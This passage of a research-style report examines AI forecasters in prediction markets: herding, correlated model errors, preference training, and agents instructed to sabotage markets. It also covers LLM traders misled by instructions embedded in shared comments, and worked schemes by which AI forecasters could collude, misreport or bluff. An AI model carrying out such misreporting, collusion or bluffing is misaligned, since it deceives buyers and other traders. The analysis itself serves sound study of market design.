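The median of 0.73 in the hard market suggests that agents inferred something beyond their own clues, each of which justified only 25 cents. But the weaker teams' prices drifted towards 75 cents in both the hard and the very hard markets, even though the correct answers were opposite. So some of the apparent success in the hard market may just be a tendency to buy Yes after seeing a Yes clue.

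People struggle with such puzzles too. Galanis cites experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Page and Siemroth reviewed 664 markets with human traders and found that prices reflected less than half of the traders' private information. The April models are also several releases old, so current models may not fail in the hardest market as they did.

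Galanis also tested starting prices of 30, 50 and 70 cents. The starting price had no detectable effect on the median market, which is further evidence that these agents did not simply accept whatever price they saw.

### Messages and planning ahead

Half of the market designs let traders post public messages, but the messages did not improve accuracy. The experiment was large enough to detect even a modest effect on the average error. In theory, rational traders would not need messages, because they would already learn everything from each other's orders. These traders did not, so messages could have helped them, and if all three had truthfully stated their clues, they would have had the answer.

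Galanis describes the agents as hoarding information. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public messages 40, and the private notes were longer on average in 99% of markets. But length is weak evidence of concealment, because the agents used the private notes to justify their trades, and a short message can reveal a clue.

Galanis therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each message revealed the trader's clue, withheld it or lied about it. Agents were most guarded in round 1 and more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Planning does not explain this pattern well. A trader that will not trade again loses nothing by being honest, so agents that plan ahead should become more open on their last turns. In a nine-round market, the first trader's last turn is round 7 and the second's is round 8, but neither became more open then. Openness did rise in round 6, when all three still had a turn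 to come.

Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, so the agents may have been reacting to those numbers. The third trader, who always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9, may also have behaved differently from the others. Either way, the agents did not plan around their own last turn. Telling them to maximise profit over all rounds, rather than the current one, had little effect on their messages and no effect on accuracy that Galanis could detect.

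This also makes deliberate collusion less likely among such agents, because holding back to avoid future punishment requires thinking about future rounds. They could still follow simpler rules that have the same effect, such as matching a rival's price cut, as GPT-5.2 tends to do. The message analysis covers only the January models.

### Ignoring the price is the opposite of herding

The agents in these two experiments gave the price too little weight, which is the opposite of herding. Suppose the merger contract now trades in an LMSR market where traders have plenty of money. Two good signals have raised the price to 84 cents, and the third trader has a bad signal.

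| Third trader | New price | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the price with its signal | 70 cents | None |
| Herds | 84 cents | Its own signal |
| Ignores what the price reveals | 30 cents | The first two signals |

When traders herd, the market price responds too little to new evidence. When they ignore each other, the price jumps toward the estimate of whoever traded last or, if each can afford only a small trade, stays too close to 50 cents. These problems need opposite corrections, so telling traders to give the market price more weight would help the agents in these experiments but make a herding agent worse.

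Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could make markets less prone to bubbles because they rely on their own information. That may be true, but a market would still forecast poorly if it avoided bubbles because nobody learned from the price.

### Forecasters that copy a displayed price

*ForecastBench* (2024) is a benchmark in which language models regularly estimate the probability of future events. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms, including Polymarket. In one version of the test, the prompt includes the platform's price or crowd forecast from about ten days before the deadline.

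Some models submit almost exactly the market price they are shown. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared 122 forecasts by GPT-4.5 with the prices displayed to it. The correlation was 0.994, the median gap was half a percentage point, and 26 forecasts matched the price exactly. GPT-4.5 was the best-performing model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer models.

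A forecast close to the market price does not prove that the model copied it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, reports that about half of the benchmark's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. Any sensible forecaster would give a forecast near the price on those questions. A model with web access could also have found a newer price by itself.

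Stronger evidence that models use the displayed price comes from running them on the same questions with and without it. ForecastBench does this with its own baseline models, and Dominus compared the results on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The median run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the median run lost accuracy by departing from it.

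GPT-4o showed a similar pattern in the benchmark's first results. Its Brier score on market questions worsened from 0.085 when it saw the price to 0.104 when it also saw news articles.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the displayed price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

### Sensible deference or lost information?

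Copying the price counts as herding only if the forecaster ignores useful information of its own. Many of the benchmark's models had no search tools or recent news, so the price was their best evidence and they were right to defer to it.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus, measured how much information of their own such models could lose by following the price. It uses 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench to compare a statistical model's predictions based on the price alone with those based on the price and a forecast. Adding a language model's forecast raised the probability assigned to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% in relative terms, and showing the language models the price did not reduce this gain. Adding forecasts from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts,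 raised it by about 9%, though that figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions.

A forecaster that does its own research can add information the market price has missed, even if its forecasts are less accurate than the price. Copying the price would lose that information. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an LLM forecasting system on heavily traded markets. The price was more accurate than the system, but a blend of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. If the system had copied the price, the blend would have been no more accurate than the price.

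Newer systems may be adding more. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI entries were about as accurate as superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, so it has an interest in the dispute. Matching superforecasters also doesn't show that a system can beat the price. In Dominus's analysis, one AI system, Cassi, and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Each did so when tested alone, but not after the correction for 527 tests.

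An agent that copies the displayed price on the benchmark is using a price about ten days old, while an agent on Kalshi or Polymarket sees the current one. Dominus found that the older price was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077 for the price on the day forecasts were due.

An agent that adopts the current price as its forecast has no reason to trade, so it does not push the price further in the crowd's direction as a cascade would. The harm is that the price never reflects its research. The agent in the earlier example found a court filing pointing to 70% but forecast the market's 40%. If it had given its own estimate a third of the weight, as in the *AIA Forecaster* blend, it would have forecast 50% and bought.

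## Why do AI forecasters make the same mistakes without copying each other?

AI forecasters can make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, went through similar training and often read the same evidence. Copies of a single model share the most mistakes. In a simulated prediction market, ten copies of a small model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies share fewer mistakes, but it is hard to say how many fewer because the usual measure counts bad luck as a shared mistake.

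If ten agents sell a merger contract because each has misread its terms, hiding the price and the other agents' trades would not prevent the mistake. To an outside observer, though, this kind of agreement looks like herding.

### How correlation limits a crowd

Suppose N forecasters answer the same questions. Each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². To get the variance of the average error, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances and divide by N²:

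[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² · [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

The average of M independent forecasters has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
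| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The formula assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. It also leaves out any bias that is the same on every question. If every forecaster sets every probability ten points too high, averaging does not remove the error, and the correlation does not reflect it.

### Where the shared part comes from

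Suppose one model answers the merger question from earlier thirty times, and its answers range from 17% to 23%, with an average of 20%. If the model has misread the terms and a careful reader would say 60%, averaging removes the few points of variation between answers but leaves an error of 40 percentage points.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder specific to one attempt. The remainders were almost uncorrelated between copies, so nothing linked the copies' errors except the shared part. But the shared part made up about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. Using thirty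 copies instead of one reduced error by a median of 1.7%. Without the shared part, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Errors were also correlated across models, at 0.59 for single answers from two different models. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this bias explained only about a sixth of the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause either. Overlapping training text is a plausible explanation, though the experiment could not isolate its effect.

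*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that one pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. One possible reason is that the questions good models still miss tend to have a tempting wrong answer.

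### Ten copies in a prediction market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, by James Begin and colleagues, tested what such errors do to a market price. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded in an LMSR market with b = 100. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The agents took turns for three rounds per question. On each turn, an agent gave an answer and a confidence, and bought if its confidence was above the price. An agent that reported 90% confidence when the price was 60 cents spent 30% of its money. Each agent started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions.

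The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten agents together provided about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market favoured the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. That difference is within the margin of error, and two other runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%, so ten copies were probably no better than one.

Adding more copies did not help. Accuracy was 67.6% with five agents, 68.0% with ten, 66.0% with twenty and 69.6% with forty, while the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

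These agents could see the price, so herding might have produced some of the correlation. But when Begin and colleagues ran copies of the same model separately, outside any market, the copies' errors still had a correlation of 0.59, so most of the agreement did not come from seeing the price.

### What preference training does

Developers usually train a chat model first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers labelled better and worse, so that it learns to favour the better one. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after this second stage, known as preference training. In every case, the second stage used a common method called direct preference optimization.

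| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The correlation between copies rose in all three cases, though the Princeton result probably overstates the effect. Before preference training, that model did little better than guessing between two answers, and random guesses produce uncorrelated errors.

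The comparison is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but part of the rise in error correlation may only reflect more consistent answers. A model that never varied its answers would have an error correlation of 1 with its copies, whatever it got wrong. Begin and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85 without any training by making the model choose its words less randomly, and accuracy changed little. They did not test whether preference training also makes models from different companies more alike, which matters more in a market where agents run on several models.

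Copies of a model can produce a better forecast together even if they become more correlated. By the formula, ten copies of the larger Tulu model were equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters before preference training and 1.3 after it, but each copy's accuracy rose by ten percentage points.

### Mixed models, assigned roles and saboteurs

Begin and colleagues also ran four small models from different developers. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 at a correlation of 0.68.

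Giving the ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, worked nearly as well, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared mistakes, because accuracy matters as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for how often two models are both wrong, given their error rates p₁ and p₂:

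P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 10.4% of questions. Replacing one with a model that halves the correlation but is wrong 30% of the time only lowers this to 9.7%. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they used models' internal activations to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

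In further trials, Begin and colleagues told some agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which agents read each other's arguments before giving a final answer.

| Honest agents | Malicious agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

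Debate did better when at least half of the agents were honest, and the market held up better when most were malicious. This is probably because malicious agents that lost their early bets had less money to spend on later questions, whereas a malicious debater can argue just as much in later debates.

In another version, the researchers programmed malicious agents to skip a bet if the right answer already cost more than 65 cents. With two honest agents and eight malicious ones, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. The agents did not decide to hold back, and the rule relied on knowing which answer was right. Begin and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the LMSR deters manipulation because it is expensive to move a price that already strongly favors one answer.

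All these results come from models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than today's best models. The questions target misconceptions that the models could all have learned from the same text, which may exaggerate the correlation. The agents also reported 90% to 100% confidence regardless of their accuracy, so they bet too heavily.

### Three models on real forecasting questions

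*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested larger models on real events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, without searching for news. On about a quarter of the questions, the models were so confident and correct that they had probably seen the outcome in training.

The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the suspect questions. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the probability of Yes by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. If such models traded in large numbers, they would tend to push up the price of Yes shares.

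Spiro then tested whether people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict. But they also moved towards the eventual outcome, and after accounting for that, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it is weak evidence that people were unaffected.

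The models may have learned their optimism from what people wrote, rather than people picking it up from the models. People's errors already resembled the models' across subjects before ChatGPT was released. For example, both overestimated probabilities on technology questions by 25 points. However, the comparison covers only five subjects.

### When bad luck looks like a shared mistake

Spiro's figure of 0.77 overstates how many mistakes the models share. In this measure, an error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Every forecaster's error therefore includes the same outcome, including the part nobody could have predicted.

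Suppose the events are coin flips. Two forecasters each predict 50% plus a random slip with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and their slips are unrelated. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the slip adds 0.01, so each forecaster's error has a variance of 0.26. The covariance of their errors is 0.25, because both errors include the same coin flip. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

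By the formula, ten such forecasters are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones, but the formula cannot show that they think alike. Averaging their forecasts would shrink the typical slip from ten points to about three. The formula correctly predicts that averaging will barely improve their Brier score, from 0.26 to 0.251, because nearly all of that score is luck.

A better measure would compare each forecast with the event's true probability, q, instead of the outcome. Luck adds the same amount to the variance and the covariance, namely the average of q(1 − q), or V for short. Removing it gives

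corrected correlation = (covariance − V) / (variance − V)

For the coin flips, this is (0.25 − 0.25) / (0.26 − 0.25), or zero, as it should be.

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, but even a perfect forecaster could not expect a Brier score below V. A good forecaster's score therefore gives an upper limit for V. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on Spiro's questions. Spiro's published figures imply that the models' errors had an average variance of about 0.162 and a covariance of about 0.125. Subtracting 0.084 from both gives a correlation of about 0.53.

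The community's forecasts were not perfect, so 0.084 removes somewhat too much, and the true figure should lie between 0.53 and 0.77. The three models would then be worth between 1.2 and 1.5 independent forecasters. This range includes shared error caused by missing information, because the models had no access to news and on some questions all lacked facts that the community knew.

Trivia and estimation questions avoid the problem because their answers are fixed, but mixing easy and hard questions creates a correlation by itself, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes. Suppose agents err independently, 10% of the time on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.12. The formula then caps the effective number at about eight, even though a majority vote of enough agents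 would get nearly every question right.

Difficulty of that kind cannot explain all the correlation researchers find. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLMs judged about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If each had an independent 40% chance of error, all nine would be wrong on about one item in 3,800. Something must have led almost every model to the same wrong answer on those 51 items.

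### Three models that nearly always say Buy

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying at least 95% of the time, even after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so Zhang counts them as equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as the average model.

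If three models always say Buy, their error correlation is 1 whether or not they studied the company, because all of them are wrong whenever the stock falls. Cohen's kappa measures how much more often the calls matched than they would by chance, given how often each model says Buy. It was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The comparison also leaves out many possible disagreements. Zhang did not count a Hold as a call, so the comparison excludes days when two models issued a Buy and the third a Hold. Claude made 1,109 calls, but all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day only 189 times. Overall, 27.5% of DeepSeek's calls were Sells, compared with 1.8% of Claude's.

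The forecasters do share an optimism, which may matter more for a market price than the correlation. In calm markets, Claude's and Gemini's forecasts were correct less often than the stocks rose, so a trader could learn little from their optimism about which stocks to buy.

### Newer models

The most recent test of forecasts, *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), had seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played. The models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.94. Averaging all seven improved on the typical model's Brier score, here measured from 0 to 2, by only 0.005.

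This is a correlation between forecasts, so the outcome does not inflate it, but it can reflect shared knowledge as well as shared mistakes. Good forecasters should agree when one team is much stronger. The best model was about as accurate as the bookmakers' final odds, which suggests that much of the agreement was justified.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, found more variety among five models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions (*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, 2026). GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained to forecast differed more. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five, but removing it from the best team of models lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5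 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. This ranking of the models' contributions is tentative because the researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it. Still, it suggests that different training can make a model's errors more independent.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also found some independence among 70 LLM forecasters. In 11 of 16 comparisons, at least one combined pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model.

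However, better models may be more alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value. What remained was more correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This measure correctly excludes responses to the true value, but it still includes sensible reactions to other facts in the scenario, such as analysts' views. The result also rests on only seven models, compared in 21 overlapping pairs.

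None of these studies reports error correlations with luck removed for models released in the second half of 2026.

### Shared evidence in a live market

Agents on a live market can search for news, which could make them either more or less alike. In the World Cup study, web search changed all seven models' explanations in the same direction. They mentioned recent form 68 percentage points more often and betting odds 60 points more often. Models that read the same odds are partly following the same price, even if they never see each other's forecasts.

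Shared sources do the most damage when they are wrong. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which every LLM trader read the same eight comments each round. The comments said that the asset's stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. When all the traders were LLMs, the final price was five to seven times as far from the true value as it was with random traders. Because the comments included an instruction, the test partly measures whether LLMs follow instructions, but agents that read the web will also find instructions there.

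The number of models in use is therefore a poor guide to how independent a market's traders are. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends also reporting how much of their evidence overlaps. Even that may not be enough, because a model affects the price only when it trades. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), changing how news of layoffs was presented shifted 40% of active trading decisions from models that mostly sold to one that only bought, even though the same models were available throughout.

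In live markets, unlike in most of these experiments, traders who do not share the error can profit by correcting the price. The correction is likely to be slower in small markets, where few people are looking.

That safeguard fails if the program that settles the contract makes the same mistake as the traders. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek judged the outcomes of prediction-market questions, and found that their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If a model like these misread a contract when settling it, the traders who had read it correctly would lose their money.

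## When does it pay an AI forecaster to misreport, alone or with others?

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who acts alone, reports once and has nothing else at stake does best by reporting honestly, and the same is true of a trade in an LMSR market. If any of these assumptions fails, misreporting can pay. Forecasters who share their rewards can guarantee themselves extra money by misreporting together. A trader who will get another turn may earn more by waiting or bluffing, and anyone who profits from the price itself has a reason to move it.

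AI agents' incentive to misreport together depends largely on who owns them. Separately owned agents have little reason to join a scheme that pays only if they split the proceeds. A company that runs many agents keeps all the proceeds anyway, and can carry out the scheme with a few lines of code.

### How forecasters who disagree can lock in a gain

Suppose a buyer asks three forecasters for the chance of rain and pays each 1 minus their Brier score. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses forecasters who believe 40%, 50% and 90%. The table compares their pay when they report honestly with their pay when all three report 60%, the average of their beliefs.

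| Belief | Honest, rain | Honest, no rain | Reports 60%, rain | Reports 60%, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Total | 2.38 | 1.78 | 2.52 | 1.92 |

The group earns 0.14 more whether or not it rains. To see why, let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the average of the n beliefs. The total penalty for honest reports is

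Σ(x − pᵢ)² = n(x − m)² + Σ(pᵢ − m)²

The first term on the right is what the group loses when everyone reports m. The second is the extra penalty for disagreeing, which the group avoids by reporting the same number. In this example, the second term is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so two forecasters who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two who believe 40% and 60%.

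A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can maximise their expected pay only by reporting their true belief. Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that under any such rule for a Yes/No event, forecasters who disagree can all submit the same report and earn more in total than by reporting honestly, whatever the outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden later extended the result to events with more than two outcomes.

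The best common report depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, which underlies the LMSR, forecasters should average their log odds instead of their probabilities. For the three rain forecasters, that gives about 64.5%. With b = 100, the group would gain about $40.

### What the buyer loses

The buyer pays more for less information. The forecasters' real opinions range from 40% to 90%, but three reports of 60% look like a consensus, so the buyer sees no reason to ask a fourth forecaster. The buyer also can't give extra weight to the forecaster it trusts most, or find out over time which of the three is best. If it calculated the correlation between their errors, it would get 1 and might conclude that they all think alike.

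Neyman and Roughgarden point out that any common report from 54.6% to 63.7% also guarantees the group a profit, so a buyer who suspects collusion can't assume that 60% is the average belief. Chun and Shachter note one case where collusion is harmless, which is when the buyer pays by the Brier score and wants only the average belief, and the group reports that average.

Some payment rules save the buyer money by making forecasters compete. Under a rule by Kilgour and Gerchak, each forecaster receives their own score minus the group's average score, so the payments add up to zero. Chun and Shachter showed that a coalition can still profit, as long as it doesn't include everyone. If the three rain forecasters were half of a group of six, they would gain 0.07 in total by colluding, and the three honest forecasters would lose the same amount.

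### Could separate agents find the scheme?

Without a way to share the money, none of the three forecasters would want to join, because each expects to earn less by reporting 60% than by reporting honestly. The expected payment falls from 0.76 to 0.72 for the forecaster who believes 40%, from 0.75 to 0.74 for the one who believes 50%, and from 0.91 to 0.82 for the one who believes 90%. They all gain only if they agree in advance to redistribute the money, for example by giving each member what it would have earned by reporting honestly plus a third of the group's 0.14 gain.

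Separate reinforcement-learning agents, each rewarded for its own score, should therefore learn to report honestly. They can't sustain the scheme through punishment either, because under an ordinary scoring rule a forecaster's pay doesn't depend on what anyone else reports, so the others can't hurt a member that returns to honest reporting. In the pricing game, by contrast, a firm could always hurt its rival by cutting its own price.

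Agents that can see each other's forecasts could still end up reporting the average without colluding. If they are about equally skilled, the average will usually be more accurate than any one agent's forecast, so each agent will score better by learning from the others and adopting it. The buyer sees the same false consensus, though, and may mistake three matching reports for three independent opinions.

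A single owner of all three agents needs no agreement, because it receives their total reward. It only has to average the agents' forecasts before submitting them. Training the agents on their combined reward would not be enough to make them misreport if they couldn't see each other's forecasts, because that reward is a sum of separate scores and each agent would still do best by reporting its own belief.

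An intermediary can do the same with other people's forecasts. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that pays each user as if it had entered their forecast, but enters the same pooled forecast for every user. The portal makes a guaranteed profit without knowing anything about the event, and the users may never notice. Neyman and Roughgarden's *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) shows that the right pooling method maximizes this guaranteed profit and makes it the same for every outcome. A company that entered thousands of customers' agents in a forecasting contest would be in the same position.

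The scheme suits contests and paid panels much better than markets. Chun and Shachter extended it to market scoring rules such as the LMSR, but only if outsiders trade before each coalition member's turn and ignore what the coalition has done. They call these conditions "rather strong". Coalition members who trade one after another in an LMSR market earn the most by moving the price to their pooled belief. Kalshi and Polymarket don't pay traders by a scoring rule. An owner whose agents disagree there can save money by pooling their forecasts, but only because the agents stop trading against each other.

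### A payment rule that removes the sure gain

Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent a guaranteed gain from collusion. Neyman and Roughgarden found one. In a slightly simplified form, forecaster i receives

S(pᵢ) − (m − 1)² · S(average of the others) + a · (average probability the others gave to what happened)

Here S is 1 minus the Brier score, m is now the number of forecasters, and a is any negative constant or a large enough positive one. The second and third terms don't depend on forecaster i's own report, so a forecaster acting alone still does best by reporting honestly.

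The second term penalises each forecaster for the others' accuracy. The factor (m − 1)² makes a coalition's total pay depend only on the average of its reports, so the coalition gains nothing by replacing 40%, 50% and 90% with three reports of 60%. Because of the third term, a coalition that changes its average will lose money under at least one outcome.

The next table shows the group's total pay when a = −1. The totals include a fixed fee of 4 per forecaster, which keeps them from being negative.

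| Reports | Scoring rule, rain | Scoring rule, no rain | New rule, rain | New rule, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 90% | 2.38 | 1.78 | 2.64 | 5.04 |
| 60% each | 2.52 | 1.92 | 2.64 | 5.04 |
| 0% each | 0 | 3.00 | 12.00 | 0 |

The three forecasters can no longer guarantee themselves a gain by misreporting together, but the last row shows that they can still expect one. If all three report a 0% chance of rain, they collect 12 in total when it rains and nothing when it doesn't. The forecaster who believes 40% expects the group's total to rise from 4.08 to 4.80, and the other two expect an even larger increase. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that their rule allows such expected gains, and they leave open whether any strictly proper rule could prevent them.

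The new rule may even make tacit collusion easier. Suppose all three forecasters believe 50%. Each expects 1.25 if everyone is honest and 2.00 if everyone reports 100%. One that goes back to honesty while the others keep lying expects 2.25. This has the same structure as the pricing game, and the same calculation shows that the threat of returning to honesty can sustain the lie if

δ ≥ (2.25 − 2.00) / (2.25 − 1.25) = 0.25

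The threshold in the pricing game was 0.39. An agent can also work out from its own pay what the others reported on average, so it would notice if one of them changed its report. A buyer who adopts this rule to stop one owner from pooling its agents' forecasts therefore gives separately owned agents a way to punish each other, which an ordinary scoring rule does not. This doesn't show that learning agents would learn to tell the lie.

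Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, proposes to remove the remaining gains by pairing forecasters at random and paying each one their own score minus their partner's. The proof covers collusion within a pair but not between forecasters in different pairs. Suppose two colluders believe 40% and 80%, and both report 60%. If the draw pairs them with each other, their total pay is zero whatever they report, so they lose nothing by colluding. If it pairs them with two outsiders, colluding raises their total pay by 0.08 whatever the outcome.

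### Why a trader might wait or bluff

A trader who expects to trade again in an LMSR market has to consider how their first trade will affect what others do. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) defines bluffing as betting against one's own information to mislead later traders and then profiting from their mistakes.

Suppose a merger needs approval from both US and EU regulators. Each approves half of all mergers, and neither decision affects the other. One trader has learned the US decision and another the EU decision. A contract on the merger's approval starts at 25 cents in an LMSR market with b = 100. The US trader goes first, then the EU trader, then the US trader again. To keep the sums finite, suppose nobody moves the price below 1 cent or above 99 cents.

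The table shows the US trader's expected profit if the EU trader assumes the first move is honest and treats an unchanged price as carrying no information.

| US trader's first move | US approved | US rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trade honestly | $14 | $28 |
| Wait | $34 | $34 |
| Bluff | $14 | $189 |

In both cases, the US trader earns more by waiting than by trading honestly. If the US approved the merger, an honest US trader moves the price from 25 to 50 cents. The EU trader can then work out the answer and profit from moving the price the rest of the way. If the US trader waits, the EU trader reveals the EU decision first, and the US trader makes the final move instead.

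The bluff works when the US trader knows the merger will fail. The trader buys until the price reaches 50 cents, as if the US had approved, which loses $41. Half the time, the EU has approved, and the deceived EU trader pushes the price to 99 cents. The US trader then makes $460 by selling until the price falls to 1 cent, and the EU trader loses $391.

The bluff would not keep working, because the EU trader would come to suspect it and stop taking a rise to 50 cents as proof that the US approved the merger. Bluffing would then be less profitable. But honesty is not stable either, because a trader gains most from lying when everyone trusts it.

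Chen and colleagues proved that honest trading is not an equilibrium when the traders' pieces of information are independent of each other, as with the two regulators, but is the only equilibrium when each piece is a separate clue to the same underlying fact. Their example of the second case is a batch of products made from either good or bad materials, where each customer sees only whether their own item breaks. Once the quality of the materials is known, learning that one item broke doesn't help predict whether another will.

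Waiting doesn't pay in the second case because other traders' signals partly replace one's own. For example, suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and two traders each have a signal that is right 70% of the time. A trader who acts on a good signal immediately expects to make $8.23. One who lets the other trade first expects to make $6.94, because the other trader will often have already moved the price in the same direction.

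An AI forecaster could gain by waiting to trade or by trading at once, depending on how its information relates to that of other agents. Agents with exclusive sources, such as one that tracks the US regulator and one that tracks the EU's, have a reason to wait. Agents that read different noisy reports about the same fact should trade at once. If two agents hold exactly the same information, whichever trades first takes the whole profit. Copies of one model that read the same news are therefore the least likely to wait, although they are also the most likely to share a mistake.

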